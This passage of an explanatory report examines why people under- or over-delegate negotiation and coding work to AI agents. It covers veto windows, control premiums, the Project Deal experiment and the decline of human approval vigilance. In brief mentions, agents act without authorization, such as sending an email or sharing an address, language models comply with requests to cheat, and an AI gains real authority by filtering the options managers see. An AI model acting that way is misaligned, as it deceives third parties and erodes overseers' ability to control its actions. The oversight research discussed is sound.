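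Some participants would have an AI agent, and others would have a human agent with the same track record. Comparing the bonuses the two groups demanded for delegating would separate a general desire for control from objections to machines or to other people making the decision.

Another group could choose between an agent that acts alone and one whose moves they can replace. They would first see how their replacements affected their earnings in practice games. If a participant knows that her replacements lose her an average of 60 cents per game, expects to keep making them, and still pays 20 cents for the right to do so, she values the final say at 80 cents or more.

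### Tasks people would give to an agent

How much people want to delegate also depends on the task. In their survey, Wheeler and colleagues showed each respondent one task from each of nine areas of life and asked how much of each task an AI should do if it could do the whole task. Respondents chose the entire task in 15 percent of cases, none of it in 16 percent, and something in between in most cases.

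Respondents were most enthusiastic about AI for travel and communication. They wanted it to do the entire task in 25 percent of communication cases. For mental health and emotional support, that figure was 10 percent, and 32 percent wanted no AI involvement. Respondents were divided on personal finance, where 17 percent wanted AI to do the entire task and 19 percent wanted no AI involvement.

None of the tasks was a negotiation. The closest were dealing with customer service and drafting messages such as a request for a pay adjustment. Haggling over a bike involves both communication and money, so the survey gives no clear prediction for it. The respondents were also unusually comfortable with AI. All had used it before, and 62 percent viewed it positively.

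The comments are more useful for designing a negotiator, because some people distinguished between preparing a decision and committing to it. One respondent wanted an AI to find and coordinate appointment times but to ask before confirming any. Another would let an agent cancel a subscription if it showed proof afterwards. For a sale, an equivalent agent might haggle freely but ask before agreeing to a price.

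Respondents also stated what they would pay for an automated version of each task. The median was $10 for a one-time service, and 29 percent of answers were zero. These figures can't be converted into control premiums because they combine the time and money a person expects to save with whatever she would miss about doing the task herself. Some of those who answered zero might have wanted payment to give the task up, but the researchers excluded negative amounts. Wanting to delegate a task is also evidently different from being willing to pay for it, since people wanted AI to do much more of their travel tasks than of mental health and emotional support, yet the median was $5 for both.

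### Letting the agent act unless vetoed

*Choose Your Agent* proposes a compromise between the Advisor and the Delegate. The agent would prepare a move, show it to the user with its reasons, and carry it out unless she vetoed it within a set time (the suggested range is 5 to 30 seconds, with a default of 15). The user would also set limits beforehand, such as a minimum gain per trade or colours the agent may not offer, and a separate check would block any move that broke them. The researchers hope this design would preserve the benefits of delegation while restoring a sense of control, but they didn't test it.

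The Advisor needs the user's approval before a move happens, whereas a veto window lets the move go ahead unless she stops it. This default can matter a great deal. In the Canadian electricity trial, households cut their peak consumption much more when the utility turned devices down unless they cancelled than when they had to turn the devices down themselves. However, a bad sale is harder to put right than an hour with less heating.

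Some reluctant principals might delegate if they kept a veto. For example, delegating under the best price ceiling costs the bike seller with a fixed control premium of $70 a total of $105.20, which is the premium plus an average of $35.20 from using the agent. She therefore prefers to set the price herself and lose $100. If a veto preserved half of what she values about control, delegating would cost her $70.20 and she would accept.

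She would probably use the veto badly at times. Suppose she rejects a quarter of the agent's prices, regardless of quality, and replaces them with her own guess. Her average pricing loss rises from $35.20 to $51.40, which is still $48.60 less than if she had refused the agent. But a seller who would have delegated without a veto loses an extra $16.20 on average by using one this way. The veto is therefore most useful for people who would otherwise refuse to delegate, and could make others worse off.

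Checking offers also takes attention. If the seller felt she had to check every offer, and this cost her more than $29.80 in time and worry, she would go back to refusing to delegate, even if she never vetoed anything. The researchers warn that checking every action would reduce the benefit of delegating. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that how closely people monitor AI agents depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and how much time and energy they have. A tired seller may let the veto window pass without judging the offer.

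Fifteen seconds might be enough for someone already looking at a chip game, but a person selling a bike could be asleep or at work when an offer arrives. A short window would have helped the Muse user only if he had been looking at his phone when the agent was about to share his address. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also cared whether they could undo an agent's action. Silence could reasonably count as consent to a counteroffer that the seller can later withdraw, but the agent should wait for explicit approval before it closes a sale or gives out an address.

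The window also has to come before the agent sends an offer, or buyers will learn that its offers aren't binding. Waiting does little harm in an online marketplace where people take hours to reply. But in Godazgar and colleagues' game, where points lost all their value within two minutes, each 15-second wait would remove an eighth of the initial value.

Researchers could test veto windows by giving some people an agent that needs approval for every move, others an agent whose moves they can veto within a set time, and others an agent that acts alone. Everyone would first see the agent's record. The researchers would need to measure how many people used each agent, how often they vetoed moves, and whether the moves they chose instead earned more than the ones they rejected. If more people delegated when they had a veto window, even though they knew their vetoes would lower their earnings,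 that would be good evidence that they valued the right to veto for its own sake.

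## Whether too little delegation later becomes too much

Someone who at first won't let an AI agent negotiate for her may end up letting it handle every sale. That is over-delegation only if she would have done better herself, even after counting the effort the agent saves her. As AI negotiators improve, handing them more decisions may be the right response, so a rise in delegation doesn't show on its own that people delegate too much.

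### When a reluctant seller switches

Suppose a seller gets $100 on average when she haggles, would pay $8 to avoid the effort, and values doing it herself at $15, which is her control premium. Haggling is worth $92 to her without the premium and $107 with it, so she delegates only if she believes the agent would get her more than $107.

At first she expects $90 from the agent and keeps the decision. She then lets it handle a few minor sales. They all end in a deal, and she never finds out that some buyers would have paid more. Her estimate rises to $110, although the agent gets $88 on average, and she delegates. This leaves her $4 worse off in money and effort. She also gives up control that she valued at $15, though the benchmark for over-delegation doesn't count that.

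A taste for control makes over-delegation less likely. Without one, the seller would delegate as soon as her estimate of what the agent could get her passed $92, so overestimating the agent by a little more than $4 would be enough. With a premium of $15, she has to overestimate it by more than $19. If her estimates were always right, she would never over-delegate, but the premium would make her under-delegate whenever the agent could get her between $92 and $107.

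In this example she was right to refuse at first, because $88 is less than $92. She can go from delegating too little to delegating too much only if the agent is better than she is at some sales and worse at others. Say it would get her $100 for an ordinary bike but only $88 for an antique one. While she sells both kinds herself, she loses $8 on each ordinary bike. If she then tries the agent on ordinary bikes, likes the results and lets it sell the antiques too, she loses $4 on each of those.

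Experiments support the assumption that people delegate more when they think better of the agent. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, general trust in automation predicted delegation as well as beliefs about the particular AI did, whereas knowing more about AI made no reliable difference. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), 56 people used an AI to answer questions about videos in a total of 392 trials. They were much more willing to delegate when they trusted the AI more than they usually did. In 45 of the 48 trials where people said they would delegate fully, they also gave one of the two highest trust ratings. But participants only stated what they would delegate, and they may have wanted their answers to match the trust ratings they had just given.

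### Bad deals that nobody notices

Project Deal, a trading experiment among Anthropic's employees, tested whether people notice when their agent gets them a poor price. In the market that counted, Claude Opus 4.5 represented all 69 employees and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Anthropic also ran three other versions with the same people and goods. One also used only Opus, and in the other two each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The agents made every deal without human approval, and participants didn't know which market would count or how the markets differed.

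Haiku, the weaker model, got worse prices than Opus. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, the same person sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

Participants hardly noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku. They rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the average was 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. They also ranked their results in the four markets after seeing what they had bought and sold in each. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus market higher and 11 the Haiku market, a split that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.345).

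Twenty-eight people are too few to show that participants couldn't tell the difference, because the result would also fit a group that could pick out the better market seven times in ten. The ranking also depended on which items people ended up with, and someone may prefer a lamp at a poor price to no lamp. The participants were volunteers from the company that makes the agents, and may have been less suspicious of the agents than other people would be.

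Nobody in Project Deal haggled for themselves, so we don't know whether the people with Haiku would have done better on their own. Delegating also saved them the effort of bargaining. The experiment therefore can't show over-delegation, but it makes the switching example more plausible. Participants had trouble telling which agent had served them better even though they could compare four results side by side, and an ordinary seller sees only one.

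A seller who tells her agent how to bargain may feel more confident and in control without getting better results. Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, while others asked for a friendly approach. Sellers who wanted hard bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set. After controlling for those prices, Anthropic found no significant effect of the aggressive instructions.

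### How approval changes with experience

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, provides the most data on how people supervise an agent as they get used to it. When Anthropic collected the data, the agent asked for permission before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval for everything. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20 percent of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions in more than 40 percent. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions.

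Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action in advance to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. Someone who reviews every action in advance has little need to interrupt, so the extra interruptions may only replace earlier refusals. The figures also compare users with different amounts of experience, so if people who distrusted the agent quit using it before their 750th session, automatic approval would become more common among the remaining users even if nobody changed their habits.

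Those who did change may have been right to. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the most challenging tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic concludes that users generally let its models do less on their own than the models could handle, which would be under-delegation. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, also found little passivity. Users pushed back after about 46 percent of their prompts, and about as often when the agent wrote all the code.

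Keeping the right to approve each action may give a user little control in practice. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the agent's requests for permission but reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes. Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. To test whether users were careless, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

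Anthropic was explaining why it was making the automated check the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than ordinary users. But low stakes can't easily explain the decline during a session, since the stakes didn't change.

If the results carry over to real work, a user who insists on approving every command herself is under-delegating the checking, because the automated check catches over six times as many dangerous commands. If she also stops reading what she approves, she gives the agent more freedom than she intended. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she keeps formal authority while the agent gains real authority. According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), an agent at a financial firm likewise has more autonomy than the firm's policy states if approvals are a formality. Park adds that an AI system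 can acquire real authority by choosing which options managers see, even if the managers keep the final sign-off.

A right to approve deals could also remove the protection that a control premium gives against delegating too much. Suppose the agent shows the seller every deal for approval, and this makes her feel as much in control as haggling would. She now keeps the $15 value of control either way, so she will use the agent once she expects more than $92 from it, instead of $107. If she approves every deal unread, she gets the agent's true average of $88 and loses $4. Overestimating the agent by a little more than $4 is now enough to make her delegate when she shouldn't, just as it would be if she didn't value control.

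*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how the same people's approvals change over time. The study followed 400 people for seven months as they reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents for public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written changes fell in the same projects over the same months, so reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient about everything.

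Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they can't rule out that the agents' code improved. Approval rose with a reviewer's experience rather than with the date, which counts against a general improvement in the code. The drop in comments is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks, because a reviewer who finds the code acceptable has less to comment on. We would need to know how many faults reviewers let through to tell whether they had become too trusting.

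*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests testing a reviewer by slipping wrong proposals among the real ones, counting how many she catches, and blocking any she approves before they take effect. The provider of an AI negotiator could test a seller in the same way by occasionally showing her an absurdly low offer.

### Saving effort

Approving deals unread saves the seller effort, which is a reason to delegate. But she may lose more through worse prices than that effort is worth. She may also not notice the loss, because she feels the effort immediately but never sees the better price she might have had.

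Wheeler and colleagues cite research showing that explanations can make people rely more on an AI's recommendations without making their decisions more accurate, particularly when the recommendations are wrong. They also cite research in which design features that force people to think for themselves reduced this overreliance, but users found them less convenient or satisfying. People may therefore prefer the design that leads them to rely on the AI too much.

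The saving can also be large enough to justify some mistakes. Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, people who use the automated check complete about 25 percent more code changes than others. More productive programmers may have adopted it first, so the check may not account for the whole difference.

Delegating can also affect how well the principal would do on her own. Suppose the seller lets the agent haggle for a year, gets out of practice and could now get only $94 herself. Haggling is then worth $86 to her after accounting for her effort, so using the agent is the better choice. She no longer over-delegates, but she is $4 worse off per sale than if she had kept haggling. A researcher who tested her only at the end of the year would miss this loss.

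### Escaping blame

A principal who values avoiding blame more than keeping control may over-delegate even if she knows exactly how good the agent is. If she is a manager, her firm bears the loss from worse deals, while she benefits from the effort she saves.

*Hiding Behind Machines* tested whether delegating to a machine reduces blame. The people whose pay depended on the puzzle answers could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to €4. After a wrong answer, they gave an average of €1.30 to decision-makers who had delegated to an algorithm and €0.85 to those who had relied on their own answers. When the agent was human, delegating made no significant difference (€0.83 compared with €0.73).

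The decision-makers didn't take much advantage of this leniency. Of those who could delegate to an algorithm, 56 percent did, compared with 46 percent of those who could delegate to a human, a difference that could be due to chance. They delegated mainly when they thought they had made many errors. The leniency is also uncertain, since the result with the algorithm was only just significant (p = 0.041). A significant effect in one group and no significant effect in the other doesn't establish that people treat the two kinds of agent differently.

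Delegation can also make dishonesty more comfortable. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people more for reporting higher die rolls. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they delegated the reports to a machine, about 75 percent asked for honesty if they had to write explicit rules, 50 percent if they picked example data to train the machine, and only 15 percent if they set a dial that ran from accuracy to profit.

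When delegation was voluntary, about half of the participants delegated, regardless of which kind of instruction was available. If people delegated in order to cheat without having to ask for it, more of them should have delegated when they could use the dial. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that delegating changes what people ask for than that people delegate because they want to cheat.

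People may also choose agents for their lack of scruples. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which principals with money to share tended to pick the human agents who would give the least away. In Köbis and colleagues' later studies, language models usually carried out requests to cheat as much as possible, while human agents did so only about 25 to 40 percent of the time. But delegation doesn't always make people more selfish. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites an experiment in which people bargained more fairly when acting through an agent they had programmed.

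The test for over-delegation counts only the principal's own result, so it leaves out harm to other people. A seller who tells her agent to get as much as possible might earn more because the agent falsely assures a buyer that a cracked frame is sound. By this test she hasn't over-delegated, but the buyer has lost money, which is a separate reason to limit what agents may do.

### Rivals who delegate

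People may also delegate because others do. Suppose buyers start using agents that bargain so well that a seller who haggles for herself gets only $95, or $87 after accounting for her effort. Her own agent still gets her $88, so delegating is now better for her in money and effort combined. But she was better off before anyone used an agent, when she ended up with $92. Pressure from rivals can therefore leave people worse off without any of them over-delegating.

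*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes a game in which people first choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain. It warns of a "race to the bottom" that destroys some of the gains from trade. For example, each side might choose an agent that refuses to make concessions, causing deals that would have benefited both sides to fall through.

There is little evidence so far that rivals push people into delegating. In Project Deal, the average price was $24.18 when an Opus seller dealt with a Haiku buyer and $18.63 when both sides had Opus. The items may have differed, but if the models caused the gap, buyers have a reason to want a better agent. The gap doesn't show that they would do worse by haggling themselves. In *Choose Your Agent*, players who made all their own proposals in Delegate games earned at least as much as those who used the AI.

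People's expectations about others could still affect how much they delegate. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports that participants delegated about 41 percent of their decisions to a language model when the other players couldn't tell, and that they expected others to do the same. They may have delegated because they expected others to, or they may have assumed that others would behave as they did.

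### People who take decisions back

Some people want to decide for themselves again after trying delegation. In two studies by Köbis and colleagues, one with die rolls and the other with tax reports, participants did the task themselves and also delegated it to human and machine agents. Afterwards, 74 percent said they would rather do it themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. But the tasks were short, so delegating saved little effort, and people might feel differently about a long negotiation.

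*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* describes a similar reaction in an experiment where artificial agents played for people in a group game about avoiding a shared loss. Most participants said afterwards that they would rather play for themselves, possibly because the agents had left them with very unequal earnings.

People also sometimes delegate less over time. In Normann and colleagues' study, full delegation to the pricing algorithm became less common with experience, and players in *Choose Your Agent* used the AI less to answer offers as the session went on.

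Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied why people regret having delegated. They had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an agent that can read files and send messages, for five everyday tasks. The students' trust in the agent was lowest for an email to a professor, at 3.10 out of 5, compared with 3.80 to 3.95 for the other tasks. Their wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for the email and at most 2.85 for the other tasks.

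All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without checking with them, although most thought the message was adequate or good. One admitted telling it to send the email but still thought it should have waited for a review. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", regret that the agent acted without enough authorization rather than that it did a poor job. Poor work may have contributed, however, since students also rated the email as the least successful task.

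Regret of this kind might stop a principal from delegating too much. The Muse user had an obvious reason to take back control once he learned that the agent had given out his address. But the seller in the switching example never learns that buyers would have paid more, so she has nothing to regret. Experience may therefore make people strict about actions they can see, such as sending a message, but careless about prices they can't judge.

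The students' reactions came from a single 45-minute session, and none had used such an agent before. None refused to use it again. Nine said they would restrict it to low-risk personal tasks and seven said they would use it for many everyday tasks, but the study did not check what they did later.

### Following the same people's premium

No study appears to have measured the same people's control premium repeatedly as they got used to an AI agent. Yu and colleagues followed the same reviewers for months, but they recorded approvals, which can rise because of habit, better code or a weaker wish for control. *DoubleAgents* (2025) reports ten people's comfort with delegation, measured three times, but the study lasted only two days and comfort doesn't show how much people would give up to keep control. Wheeler and colleagues call for long-term research on whether people keep the same boundaries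 after an agent succeeds or fails.

Such a study would have to track beliefs separately from the premium, because a change in either could make the seller delegate. Every month, researchers could ask her how much she expects the agent to get for her. They could then use fees and bonuses like those proposed for the chip game to find the lowest amount at which she would delegate. If she still requires $107 but her estimate has risen from $90 to $110, her beliefs have changed. If she now requires only $95, and haggling still earns her $100 and costs her $8 in effort, her premium has fallen from $15 to $3. The researchers would also need to randomly assign some sales to her and the rest to the agent. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether she had started to delegate too much or had stopped delegating too little.
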